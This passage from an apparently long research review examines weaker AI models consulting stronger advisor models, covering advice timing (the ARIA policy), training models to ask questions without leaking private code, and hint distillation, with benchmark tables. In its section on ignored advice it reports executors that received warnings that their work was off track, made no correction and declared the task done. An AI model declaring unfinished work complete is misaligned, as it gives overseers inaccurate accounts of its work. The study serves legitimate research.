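The fourth row shows that an early reminder to call the advisor can lower performance. After the reminder, Haiku called the advisor at once in 98% of cases and Sonnet in 74%. If the executor had not yet read the problem properly, the advisor had almost nothing to work from. Anthropic thinks such a call can also replace a later, better-timed one. It describes the drop only as a correlation, and the same reminder did no harm on a browsing workload where the executor already consulted the advisor in 86% of cases.

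With Opus, the rule helped on some tasks but made the model consult needlessly on others that needed no planning, so the effects roughly cancelled. These are all internal tests, and Anthropic gives a sample size only for the browsing test that showed a loss, which had 1,266 problems. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs of that size is at most 2 points, so a 4-point loss is probably real.

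In Anthropic's tests, asking the advisor to stay under 80 words made executors consult it more often, although the total cost still fell.

### When consulting lowers the score

An agent that chooses when to ask for advice can still do worse with it than without it. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) let agents call an advisor up to three times per task. One advisor was Kimi K3, a large model that was given instructions for the role but not trained for it. The tasks included MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages, and simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Each agent tried every task eight times.

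| Agent | Task | Alone | With Kimi K3's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MuSiQue, passages supplied | 21.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | MuSiQue, Wikipedia search | 10.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Shop | 44.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Airline | 31.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MuSiQue, passages supplied | 46.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Shop | 50.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Airline | 74.4% | 62.5% |

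Kimi K3 scored 38.6% alone on MuSiQue with the passages supplied, so its advice to Qwen3-4B closed 7.6 of the 17.0 points between the two models, a PGR of 0.45. Qwen3.8-27B did better than Kimi K3 on those questions, so Qwen's drop to 41.1% isn't evidence against advice from a stronger model. An advisor's reputation and size are poor guides to how well it does on these questions, as price was in the solo runs on SWE-bench Lite. The 12-point drop on the airline tasks is harder to dismiss, though there were only 20 of them.

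Even a capable model may need training to give good advice. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B as an advisor, rewarding it when the agent succeeded. The original Qwen3-4B scored 46.9% on MuSiQue with passages when advised by this copy, compared with 29.1% when advised by Kimi K3. The researchers warn that on very short tasks, this training could teach the advisor to solve the task itself and give the agent the answer to copy.

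The study also describes two ways for a program to call the advisor instead of leaving the timing to the agent. The program can call with a fixed probability at every step, or once at a random step within a set range. Either method can beat the agent's own timing in some settings, but only if the developer picks a suitable probability or range, and neither depends on how the work is going.

### Learning when to consult

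A program can learn from past runs when to give advice. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) built one called ARIA, which is separate from both the advisor model and the executor, the model doing the task, and decides when the executor gets advice. Training ARIA leaves both models unchanged. ARIA does not use the executor's reports about itself, because the researchers reasoned that language models are poor at finding their own errors and judging their own confidence.

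ARIA runs inside Magentic-One, an agent system in which an "orchestrator" tracks progress and gives the executor its instructions. The work stops at three kinds of contact point, and at each one ARIA either stays silent or consults the advisor:

- Before the executor's next step, where the advice becomes part of the orchestrator's next instruction.
- When progress has stalled, where the advice arrives before the orchestrator makes a new plan.
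- Just before delivery of the final answer, where the advisor reviews the solution. If it judges that the work is off track, the executor gets one more round of revision.

The advisor reads the task and the full record of the work. As with Anthropic's tool, it can't run anything, and the executor can ignore its advice.

#### The 24 states

ARIA reduces the situation at each contact point to three facts:

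- How far along the work is, with four values. The first contact point counts as "frame", the next two as "explore", all later ones as "reason", and the one before delivery as "deliver".
- What the latest output showed, with three values: nothing run yet, output without an error, or output with an error such as a crash or a failed test.
- Whether the executor has already received advice on this task.

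That gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states. Output without an error doesn't mean the repair is right, since the program can still do the wrong thing. With so few states, ARIA reaches most of them often enough to learn from a small number of tasks, and a person can read the whole policy as a table.

#### The return and the learning rule

Each run gets a score, called its return, that rewards success and charges for advice:

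*G* = *Y* − *λ* × (*c* ÷ *Δ*) × *N*

A run's score is *Y* − *λNc*/*Δ*, where *Y* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, *N* is the number of consultations, *c* is the average cost of one consultation, and *Δ* is the average cost per task if the model consulted at every contact point. The developer sets *λ*, which controls how much each consultation lowers the score, and the main experiment used 0.10. On SWE-bench, *c* was about 4.9 cents and *Δ* about 16.6 cents, so each consultation lowered the score by 0.10 × 4.9 ÷ 16.6, or about 0.03. A success after three consultations scores 0.91, and a failure without any scores 0. A consultation that leads to no further calls therefore improves the expected score if it raises the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points.

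ARIA learns by averaging the results of past runs, a method known as Monte Carlo control. For every state, it keeps one average for the runs in which it consulted there and another for the runs in which it did not. Each run contributes its final outcome minus the charge for consultations from that point on. Suppose ARIA has reached the state "deliver, no error, no earlier advice" 20 times. It consulted in ten of these runs, and six succeeded. It did not consult in the other ten, and two succeeded. If there were no later consultations, the averages are 0.57 (0.60 minus a charge of 0.03) and 0.20, so ARIA would consult in that state in future.

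ARIA sometimes has to try the choice that looks worse to get data on both. During training, it chose at random 40% of the time at first, and this rate fell to 10% after 110 runs. For the test, the researchers froze the table, and ARIA always took the choice with the higher average. It stayed silent if the averages were tied or if it was in a state it had not encountered before. It could consult at most four times per task.

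#### Models and tasks

The executor was Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort, and the advisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. The capability gap therefore reflects differences in both model and effort, and the study does not show how much Flash would have gained from more effort without advice.

| Benchmark | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | About 50 | 50 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27 | 50 |
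| τ²-bench, phone company customer service | 20 | 40 |

No test task appeared in training. Sowietzki and colleagues trained ARIA three times on each benchmark, with about 150 to 160 runs each time, and ran every test condition three times. For SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, they chose training tasks that at least one of the two models had solved. This is reasonable because tasks the models always fail give no information about timing, but it made the training tasks easier than the test tasks.

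### ARIA's share of the gap and of the cost

On the 50 SWE-bench tasks, the executor alone resolved 18.0% for $11.48 and the advisor alone resolved 62.0% for $45.90. ARIA resolved 48.0% for $22.09. Its PGR is:

(48.0 − 18.0) ÷ (62.0 − 18.0) = 30.0 ÷ 44.0 ≈ 0.682

Sowietzki and colleagues measure cost on the same kind of scale, from 0 for the executor alone to 1 for the advisor alone. They call the result the cost share:

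(22.09 − 11.48) ÷ (45.90 − 11.48) = 10.61 ÷ 34.42 ≈ 0.308

The difference between the two, 0.37, is the excess recovery. It compares the advice with the simplest alternative, giving randomly chosen tasks to the stronger model and the rest to the weaker one. Such a mixture recovers the same share of the gap as its share of the extra cost, so its excess recovery is 0. At ARIA's cost of $22.09, the mixture would resolve about 31.6% of the tasks, compared with ARIA's 48.0%.

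The researchers tested several other timing rules with the same two models. The PGR and cost share in this table are calculated from the published success rates and costs. Each cost is for one run through all 50 tasks.

| When the advice comes | Calls per task | Resolve rate | Cost | PGR | Cost share | Excess recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (executor alone) | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
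| First contact point only (a plan) | 1 | 24.0% | $10.90 | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Random contact points | 2.5 | 28.0% | $17.33 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| When the orchestrator chooses | 0.4 | 29.3% | $15.77 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Every contact point, up to 4 calls | | 34.0% | $21.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Fixed schedule | 2.8 | 41.3% | $21.50 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| ARIA | 2.8 | 48.0% | $22.09 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
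| Every contact point, up to 10 calls | | 54.7% | $27.81 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Advisor does the task | | 62.0% | $45.90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Routing and cascades did worse for their cost. The router RouteLLM resolved 30.0% of tasks for $25.03. The cascade AutoMix resolved 52.0% but cost $59.68, more than using the stronger model alone.

### Timing and amount

The random condition gives the best evidence that timing matters. It used the same advisor and the same rules for delivering advice as ARIA, and 91% as many consultations, but resolved 28.0% of the tasks compared with ARIA's 48.0%. The fixed schedule followed Anthropic's recommendations, giving advice at the beginning and end of the work and when progress stalled. It used almost exactly as many consultations as ARIA and came much closer to ARIA's result.

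Over three runs of 50 tasks, ARIA succeeded 72 times, the fixed schedule 62 times and random timing 42 times. ARIA's lead over random timing is unlikely to be chance, but its smaller lead over the fixed schedule could be, because all three runs used the same 50 tasks. ARIA was also trained on other tasks from the same benchmark. On this evidence, a developer without such data would lose little by starting with a sensible fixed schedule.

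A plan alone helped little. The success rate rose from 18.0% to 24.0%, which is nine more successes in 150 runs, and results with the plan varied considerably from one run to the next. In the study by Gandhi and colleagues, most plans recovered about 40% of the gap, but the stronger model had read the relevant files first. Here the advisor gave its advice before the executor had done anything, so it had only the task description to work from.

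When the orchestrator could choose whether to consult, it did so on fewer than half of the tasks, and 77% of its calls came in the last third of the work. This matches Anthropic's finding that models tend to ask too rarely on coding tasks. The consultations seem to have been quite productive per call, but there were too few to recover much of the gap.

Advice at every contact point did worse than a similar amount of advice at selected ones, probably because of the limit of four calls. A program that consults at every opportunity uses them all at the start of a long task and has none left for the end. More advice did help on SWE-bench as long as some of it came late. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, the resolve rate rose from 34.0% to 54.7%, higher than ARIA's. With the higher limit, the program consulted nearly twice as often as ARIA and cost about $6 more per run, for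 nearly the same excess recovery.

#### Advice just before delivery

ARIA placed 53.5% of its SWE-bench consultations just before delivery. All three trained versions consulted at that point when the latest output was free of errors, and none consulted at the first contact point. Because ARIA made some of its choices at random during training, the researchers could estimate how much a consultation raised the chance of success in a given state. The estimate was 54 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 85) for a consultation before delivery with error-free output and no earlier advice. If the executor had already received advice, the estimate was 24 points (4 to 45).

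The intervals are wide, and the researchers calculated 35 of them without correcting for multiple comparisons. Eleven excluded zero, compared with about two expected by chance alone. Of those eleven, the five at the delivery stage were all positive.

A late review can catch a repair that runs but doesn't fix the bug, which is the kind of mistake an executor is least likely to notice. But when the advisor judged before delivery that the work was off track, the executor also got an extra round of revision. The study has no condition in which the executor gets an extra round without advice, so some of the benefit may come from the round itself and not from what the advisor wrote.

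Anthropic's suggested prompt tells the executor that the first call for advice, made before it has settled on an approach, adds most of the value. ARIA's results on SWE-bench suggest that the last call does. The two conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic wants the first call to come after some exploration, and ARIA also often consulted once there was clean output to look at. Both indicate that advice given before any work is of little use.

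#### Other kinds of work

The best timing was different outside software repair, and ARIA's advantage was not always as large.

| When the advice comes | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| First contact point only | 24.0% | 70.0% |
| Random contact points | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| When the orchestrator chooses | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| Every contact point, up to 4 calls | 35.3% | 87.5% |
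| Fixed schedule | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| ARIA | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Advisor does the task | 51.3% | 98.3% |

ARIA's PGR was 0.44 on Terminal-Bench and 0.81 on τ²-bench. On Terminal-Bench, it did no better than the fixed schedule but cost 9% less. Terminal-Bench tasks range from data analysis to system administration, so a pattern learned on one may not suit the next. On τ²-bench, ARIA made 82% of its consultations in the middle of the conversation and hardly any at the end. A customer service agent changes the customer's account during the conversation, so a review just before the end may come too late to undo a mistake.

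Timing also had some effect when the stronger model took over the work instead of advising. *LEASH* (2026) describes a computer-use system that hands control to the stronger model when the weaker one appears uncertain. On the tasks where it handed over control most often, the system succeeded 64.6% of the time at $0.67 per task. With the timing of the handovers shuffled, it succeeded 60.4% of the time at $0.79 per task.

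#### The price of advice

Sowietzki and colleagues also raised *λ* to make ARIA consult less often on SWE-bench. At 0.35, it consulted 2.0 times per task and resolved 34.0% of tasks. At 0.50, it consulted 1.6 times and resolved 29.3%. Excess recovery fell from 0.37 to 0.15 at the first setting and 0.11 at the second, so the consultations that ARIA gave up had been worth making. The researchers recalculated both policies from the original training runs instead of training new ones, which may have made the policies worse.

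All of these results come from one pair of Google models in one agent system. A stronger executor might need less help before delivery, and a pair from different companies might work together less well. The test sets have only 40 or 50 tasks each. There is good evidence that timing can matter, but the schedule ARIA learned for SWE-bench may not suit another pair.

### Advice that the executor ignored

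Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled each failed run by its main cause, using a published list of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. When the executor worked alone on SWE-bench, 86% of its failures came from poor checking, such as declaring a bug fixed without a proper test. With ARIA, that share fell to 34%.

Ignored advice was now the main cause of ARIA's remaining failures, accounting for 58% of them. The share was 16% with random timing, 47% with the fixed schedule and 71% with constant consultation at up to ten calls. It was zero when the orchestrator chose to consult, perhaps because a model is more likely to use advice it has asked for. But the orchestrator also received so little advice that it had little to ignore.

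Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the advisor and the judge, so its judgments might have been biased toward attributing failures to the executor ignoring advice. To check, the researchers read 40 of the failed runs. They agreed with the judge on the main cause of failure in 35, but in only seven of the ten from ARIA. They also found that in every advised run where the final consultation warned that the work was off track, the executor received the warning, made no correction and declared the task done.

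Some of the ignored advice was probably wrong or too hard for the executor to carry out. ARIA failed in 78 of its 150 SWE-bench runs, and the executor ignored advice in 58% of those failures, or about 45. If all 45 had succeeded, ARIA would have resolved 78% of the tasks, far more than the 62% that the advisor resolved by itself.

Executors ignored advice most often just before delivery, in 36% to 40% of cases, which is also when ARIA consulted most. An executor that has just judged its work finished may be especially unlikely to act on advice that more is needed. On τ²-bench, where most of the advice came earlier, the rate stayed below 7%.

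## Training the weaker model to ask for advice and follow it

The weaker model often asks for advice too little or too late, and it often ignores the advice it gets. ARIA worked around the first problem by not letting the weaker model decide when to ask, but ignored advice then became the main cause of its failures on SWE-bench. Training the weaker model could address both problems. It could also teach the model to give the stronger model necessary information that it may otherwise leave out, which matters when the stronger model sees only the question and not the whole transcript.

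### Learning when to ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents ask for facts they can't find themselves. The researchers put three to five gaps in each task by removing a necessary fact or making the instructions ambiguous or contradictory. The agent could get the missing information from a tool by asking the right question. With all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask, it solved 9.4%, and its questions covered only about a third of the gaps. The tool stood in for a person who knew the requirements, so the result is weak evidence about advice on how to fix a bug, although in both cases the agent first has to notice that it needs help.

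Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. The model received a reward of 0.3 for a question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Even without that final reward, asking a question increases the expected reward if the question has more than a one in four chance of being relevant. On 30 new tasks of each kind, the trained model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software repair, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned something general about noticing gaps.

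Kim, Li and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Ask*, trained a small model to consult a larger one on mathematics and programming problems. Untrained small models often asked less on harder problems, and on the problems where they did ask, the advice often lowered their accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in three stages:

1. **When to ask.** The model tried each problem 16 times alone. If it succeeded at most 12 times, the problem counted as one that needed advice. The model then earned a reward for asking on those problems and for not asking on the others.
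2. **What to ask.** A second copy of the model learned to write the question. It earned a reward only if the advisor could answer the question as written, the advice stayed within a length limit and the final answer was correct.
3. **How to use the answer.** The first model practiced on complete runs. Once the advice had arrived, only a correct final answer earned a reward.

After the first stage, the model asked for advice on about 20% of the problems in MATH500, a fairly easy set, and 85% of those in AIME. The correlation between a problem's difficulty and the rate of asking rose from −0.32 to 0.75. But the labels depend only on how well the model does alone, so a problem that is too hard for both models still counts as needing advice. When the length limit was generous, the model increasingly asked the advisor to solve the whole problem rather than give a hint.

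SWE-Protégé (Kon and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to software repair. It trains a small model to recognize when it needs an expert and to act on the guidance, while the small model still does all the work on the code. According to Kim and colleagues, the training penalizes every run in which the model never calls the expert. This directly discourages the model from asking too rarely, but it also penalizes the model for fixing an easy bug by itself.

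Models can also ask for advice too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports experiments in which three models kept consulting an expert even when doing so was certain to lower their score.

### Rewarding help without creating dependence

A model has little incentive to learn to answer alone if it earns full reward for correct answers reached with help. *SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reduces the reward for assisted answers. The student model first tries a science question alone. If it fails, a teacher model explains the mistake and the student tries again. A correct answer on a later attempt earns only the average reward of all earlier attempts in the same batch of questions.

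Suppose the student answers 40 of 100 questions correctly on the first attempt and earns 1 for each. A correct second attempt then earns the average reward so far, which is 0.4. If the student gets 30 of the other 60 right, it has earned 40 + 12 = 52 over 160 attempts, and a correct third attempt earns 52/160, or about 0.33. The student still earns a reward for assisted successes, but it earns more by solving the question unaided. Liu and colleagues report that the best results required both the teacher's guidance and the falling reward.

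This is almost the opposite of SWE-Protégé's penalty. A model that asks readily may be useful if the stronger model will still be available after training. Otherwise, the training should reward independence.

### Asking without revealing private code

A company may run a weaker model on its own computers to keep its code private. If that model consults a stronger one over the internet, its questions can reveal what the company wanted to protect. In *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to ask useful questions that reveal less. The stronger model receives only the question and a fixed set of instructions, and the small model can consult it up to three times per task.

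Before training, the small model rarely requested advice, and its questions were poor. It consulted DeepSeek-V3.2 in 72 of 1,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, and 59 of those 72 runs failed. In 40 of the 59, it had edited a file that the human fix also changed, so it often found the right file but not the right change. Its run had usually produced an error trace or a failing test before it requested advice, but none of the questions in the failed runs included a trace. Seven of its 101 questions were word-for-word copies of the example in its instructions, which was about an error unrelated to the task.

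#### What a question may contain

The model learns to describe each private item by its role and type, such as "the constructor of a shared auth-token object". A question may include the symptom, the expected behavior, the structure of the bug, what the model has ruled out and the decision it needs help with. The question should leave out file paths, the names of functions and variables, and any code. It also may not use placeholders such as "IDENT_3", because the expert can't tell from them what the item does.

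To produce examples, Jiang and colleagues made the model ask a question at step 10 of a repair and every 12 steps after that. They kept the questions from successful repairs, and a separate copy of DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote them. A rewritten question had to pass four checks:

- It contained no passwords or similar secrets, and a detector flagged at most two possible private names.
- It revealed fewer private names than the original question.
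- It was a short piece of plain prose that ended in a question or request.
- It still led to a successful repair. The researchers restored the repair to the moment of the original question, sent the rewritten one to the expert and let the small model continue. The resulting patch had to pass the task's tests.

The last check can't show that the advice was necessary, since the model might have finished the repair without it. The researchers trained the model on 300 questions that passed, together with steps from its own successful repairs.

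#### What the questions revealed

The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified. A copied fragment is a sequence of five code tokens that also appears in the files or output the model has read. All rows except the last use DeepSeek-V3.2 as the expert.

| Small model | Resolve rate | Runs with a question | Private names per question | Copied fragments per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.6% | 4.8% | 4.42 | 8.4 |
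| Untrained, told to protect privacy | 23.8% | 1.4% | 4.64 | 9.5 |
| Untrained, with a program that masks names | 25.0% | 4.6% | 0.97 | 6.0 |
| Trained | 37.6% | 7.4% | 1.20 | 5.9 |
| Trained, with Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.6% | 7.6% | 2.31 | 4.8 |

When told to protect privacy, the untrained model revealed less in total, but only because it almost stopped asking questions. Each question it did ask revealed no less than before. Jiang and colleagues call this "privacy by silence", and it is a good reason to report both how often a model asks and what each question reveals.

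The trained model revealed an average of 0.12 private names per task with DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 0.30 for the untrained model and 0.06 with the masking program. A company could also use the masking program on the trained model's questions. These figures count only literal copies, and a description precise enough to get useful advice may still let the expert's provider infer something about how the software works.

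When the model was trained without the replay check, its questions revealed fewer names, but its resolve rate with Opus fell from 40.6% to 22.4%, below the 25.3% of the untrained model working alone. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to leave out details needed for the repair. But if this version asked questions about as rarely as the full one, bad questions could have spoiled at most about 8% of the runs, too few to explain the whole 18-point drop. Most of the drop would then have to come from training making the model worse at its ordinary repair work.

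Training made the model ask more often but no earlier, with the typical question coming at step 39 instead of step 38. None of the training examples taught it when to ask, so the higher rate was a side effect. The study didn't measure how often the model followed the advice. Runs in which the model asked a question succeeded 46.8% of the time after training, up from 18.1%, but the gain could come from better questions, better use of the answers or better repair skills.

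### Hints that are present only in training

The weaker model can also use hints during training and then work without them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, used this approach on two models, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.5-Air. They first trained both on successful repairs by a third model, Kimi-K2, so that they could operate the tools. They then repeated the following steps for three rounds, using about 2,400 Python repair tasks:

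1. The model attempts the tasks without hints.
2. For each failure, DeepSeek-V3 reads a shortened record of the attempt and the correct patch, and writes a hint of two or three sentences.
3. The model tries the task again with the hint added to the issue.
4. The researchers train the model on its successful attempts, both with and without hints.

On SWE-bench Verified, with no hints at test time, Qwen's resolve rate rose from 43.0% to 51.2% and GLM's from 35.2% to 42.0%. Training only on successful attempts made without hints took Qwen to 44.0% and GLM to 38.0%. The hints therefore seem to have added about 7 points for Qwen and 4 for GLM beyond the same training without them. On 500 tasks, chance could explain GLM's 4-point difference much more easily than Qwen's 7-point difference.

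The gain was mainly in reliability. Qwen solved 70.2% of tasks at least once in five attempts, the same as with one of the rival methods, under which it solved 45.6% on the first attempt. The evidence that the gain carries over to other programming languages is weaker. Qwen resolved 21.0% of SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 18.3% after training without hints, but another method also reached 21.0%.

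DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the hints, does worse than the trained models on SWE-bench Verified, so the hints did not come from a stronger model. It could write useful hints because it had seen the correct patch and where the attempt went wrong, so the result is poor evidence about what a stronger model could teach without seeing the answer.

Wang and colleagues describe the hints as high-level guidance that teaches strategy, but their published example is much more specific. In a task from the data library pandas, the issue is a request for a new argument called "suffixes". The hint gives the argument's name as "result_names" and lists its default values. A model can't work out that name from the issue, however well it reasons. Such a hint might still make an otherwise impossible task usable for practice, since the model then writes the rest of the repair itself.

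The hints worked best at the start of an attempt. When the researchers inserted them partway through, Qwen reached 47.2% instead of 51.2%. This is consistent with the evidence that early plans are unreliable, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote these hints after seeing both a failed attempt and the solution. In a rival method, DeepSeek-V3 chose among Qwen's proposed actions at every step. This solved slightly more of the previously failed tasks, but Qwen reached only 45.8% after training on the results. Wang and colleagues think a model learns more easily from attempts in which it chose all the actions itself.

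### Measuring the solo score again

If training improves the weaker model's own repair work, comparing its score with hints after training to its score without hints before training overstates how much the hints helped. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by also testing their trained model with consultation switched off.

| Small model | Expert | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
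| Untrained | None | 25.3% | 20.2% |
| Untrained | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.6% | 24.7% |
| Trained | None | 36.2% | 24.7% |
| Trained | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.6% | 29.2% |
| Trained | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained | Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.6% | 43.8% |

With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the expert, the trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified was 12.3 percentage points higher than the untrained model's score alone. Without an expert, the trained model still scored 10.9 points higher. The expert therefore added 1.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

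The choice of solo score can change PGR severalfold. If the expert resolved 70% of the tasks alone (an illustrative figure), PGR would be (37.6 − 25.3) ÷ (70 − 25.3), or 0.28, with the old solo score and (37.6 − 36.2) ÷ (70 − 36.2), or 0.04, with the new one.

Even when measured against the new solo score, the remaining gain may not have come from advice. On Terminal-Bench, Jiang and colleagues attribute 19.1 points, or 17 of the 89 tasks, to consulting Opus. But the model consulted Opus on only 10 tasks, so at least seven of the additional successes came on tasks where it received no advice. The researchers ran each condition only once on this benchmark, so ordinary variation between runs is a likely cause. An easy check is to compare the gain with the share of runs that include a question, since advice can't add more than that.

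Training can also lower the model's solo score, particularly if it rewards relying on help. Suppose a model resolves 40% of tasks alone before training, and afterwards resolves 30% alone and 45% with hints. The hints add 15 points to the trained model's score, which is the relevant gain when deciding whether to keep paying for the advisor. But the trained model with hints scores only 5 points higher than the original model did alone, and that is the gain to consider when deciding whether to adopt the arrangement at all.

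Wang and colleagues also compared Qwen with a model that had the same amount of training but no hints, so they can attribute part of Qwen's gain to the hints. Jiang and colleagues did not train a version on repair steps alone, so their 10.9-point gain might have come entirely from extra practice at repairing code rather than from learning to ask.

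## How the gain depends on the two models and on extra computation

Hints can help more when the capability gap is wider, because the advisor can supply more information that the executor lacks. But if the gap is wide because the executor is very weak, the executor may be unable to use the hints. If both effects hold, the gain should be largest when the gap is moderate.

### When the two models are close

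Anthropic warns that advice helps less as the executor approaches the advisor in capability. This fits the results of its reminder to consult the advisor, which helped Haiku 4.5 but not Sonnet or Opus. But the reminder also changed how often and how early each model consulted, so the capability gap may not be the only reason for the difference. Anthropic's advisor tool rejects any advisor that is less capable than the executor, but it lets equally capable models, such as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, advise each other.

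A model that advises itself gains little. In *ORACLE-SWE*, signals that the weaker model had found itself added at most 4 points, and GPT-5-mini did no better when it was both manager and worker in Liu's ManagerWorker. In *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026), two open models wrote their own plans before starting tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their resolve rates rose by 1.8 to 2.4 points across two agent programs. With 500 tasks, any one of these gains could be due to chance, though the rate rose in all four cases.

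An advisor can still help a very capable executor if it has information that the executor lacks. The executor in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) was a financial research agent that already led its benchmark's leaderboard. The model that wrote the advice had seen the scoring criteria for the training questions, along with four earlier answers to each question and their scores. It advised the agent on matters such as which sources to use, how long the answer should be and whether to search the web. The agent's score on the essential criteria rose from 63.0% to 69.3%. With an advisor trained on such advice instead, the score rose by 6.2 points. These gains came from knowing where earlier answers had gone wrong, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a capability gap.

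### When the executor is too weak

The best way to study this limit is to keep the advisor the same and change the executor. Gandhi and colleagues did this by having o3-mini write plans for four executors on the same 300 tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the weakest executor and so the furthest behind o3-mini, resolved only 11 more tasks with the plans than without them. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B resolved 24 more, GPT-4o-mini 22 more and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the strongest, 15 more. The two executors of intermediate strength gained the most, as expected if both limits apply, but differences of ten or so tasks could easily be due to chance.

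Kimi K3's advice on the simulated shop tasks also helped only the more capable executor, Qwen3.8-27B, and not the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern. Models were given picture puzzles described in words, once with no answer choices and once with a list of eight. The list gave every model the same help, though it was not a hint from another model. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 41.0% to 69.7%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose only from 22.6% to 27.6%. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 0.9% without the list and zero with it, although guessing at random from the list would have scored 12.5%. A model can do worse than guessing if it doesn't reply with one of the available choices.

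In software repair, a weak executor may be unable to operate the tools, and an explanation of the bug won't help a model that keeps writing invalid commands. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) used GPT-5 to read the last 20 turns of each failed run and choose the main cause of failure. Errors in using tools accounted for 42.0% of Qwen3 32B's failures, the highest share of any model. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 operated the tools well but struggled when the repair was complex.

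Weaker models also tend to fail earlier in a repair. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a language model judged the stage where each failed SWE-bench run first went wrong. Nemotron-3 30B never found the right file in more than half of its failed runs. When the much larger Nemotron-3 550B failed, it had usually found the right file and lines but written a faulty patch. This suggests that a hint giving the location is more useful to the smaller model. But the judge recorded only the first mistake, and a model given the right location may still fail at the next stage, as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did with GPT-4o-mini's plans.

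The executor also has to follow the advice. *From Plan to Action* (2026), which analyzed 21,120 runs by programming agents, found that agents often struggle to follow the plans they receive.

### Twelve pairs of models

The table lists pairs for which a study gives all three scores needed to calculate PGR, ordered from the widest gap to the narrowest. Gaps are in percentage points, rounded to the nearest whole number.

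| Weaker model | Stronger model | Tasks | Weaker alone | With hints | Stronger alone | Gap | PGR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 18.0% | 48.0% | 62.0% | 44 | 0.68 | Sowietzki and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini | SWE-bench Lite | 15.3% | 29.3% | 45.3% | 30 | 0.47 | Gandhi and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 21.3% | 34.7% | 51.3% | 30 | 0.44 | Sowietzki and colleagues |
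| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | o3-mini | SWE-bench Lite | 4.7% | 8.3% | 33.7% | 29 | 0.13 | Gandhi and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ²-bench | 72.5% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 26 | 0.81 | Sowietzki and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | o3-mini | SWE-bench Lite | 14.3% | 22.3% | 33.7% | 19 | 0.41 | Gandhi and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | SWE-bench Lite | 15.3% | 22.7% | 33.7% | 18 | 0.40 | Gandhi and colleagues |
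| Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 | SWE-bench Pro | 75% | 84% | 92% | 17 | 0.53 | Krohn |
| Qwen3-4B | Kimi K3 | MuSiQue | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.6% | 17 | 0.45 | Polezhaev and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | o3-mini | SWE-bench Lite | 20.3% | 25.3% | 33.7% | 13 | 0.37 | Gandhi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-4o-mini | SWE-bench Lite | 4.7% | 4.7% | 15.3% | 11 | 0 | Gandhi and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SWE-bench Lite, 200 tasks | 50.5% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 10 | 1.2 | Liu |

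PGR does not rise or fall steadily with the gap. Among the four pairs with gaps of 26 to 30 points, it ranges from 0.13 to 0.81.

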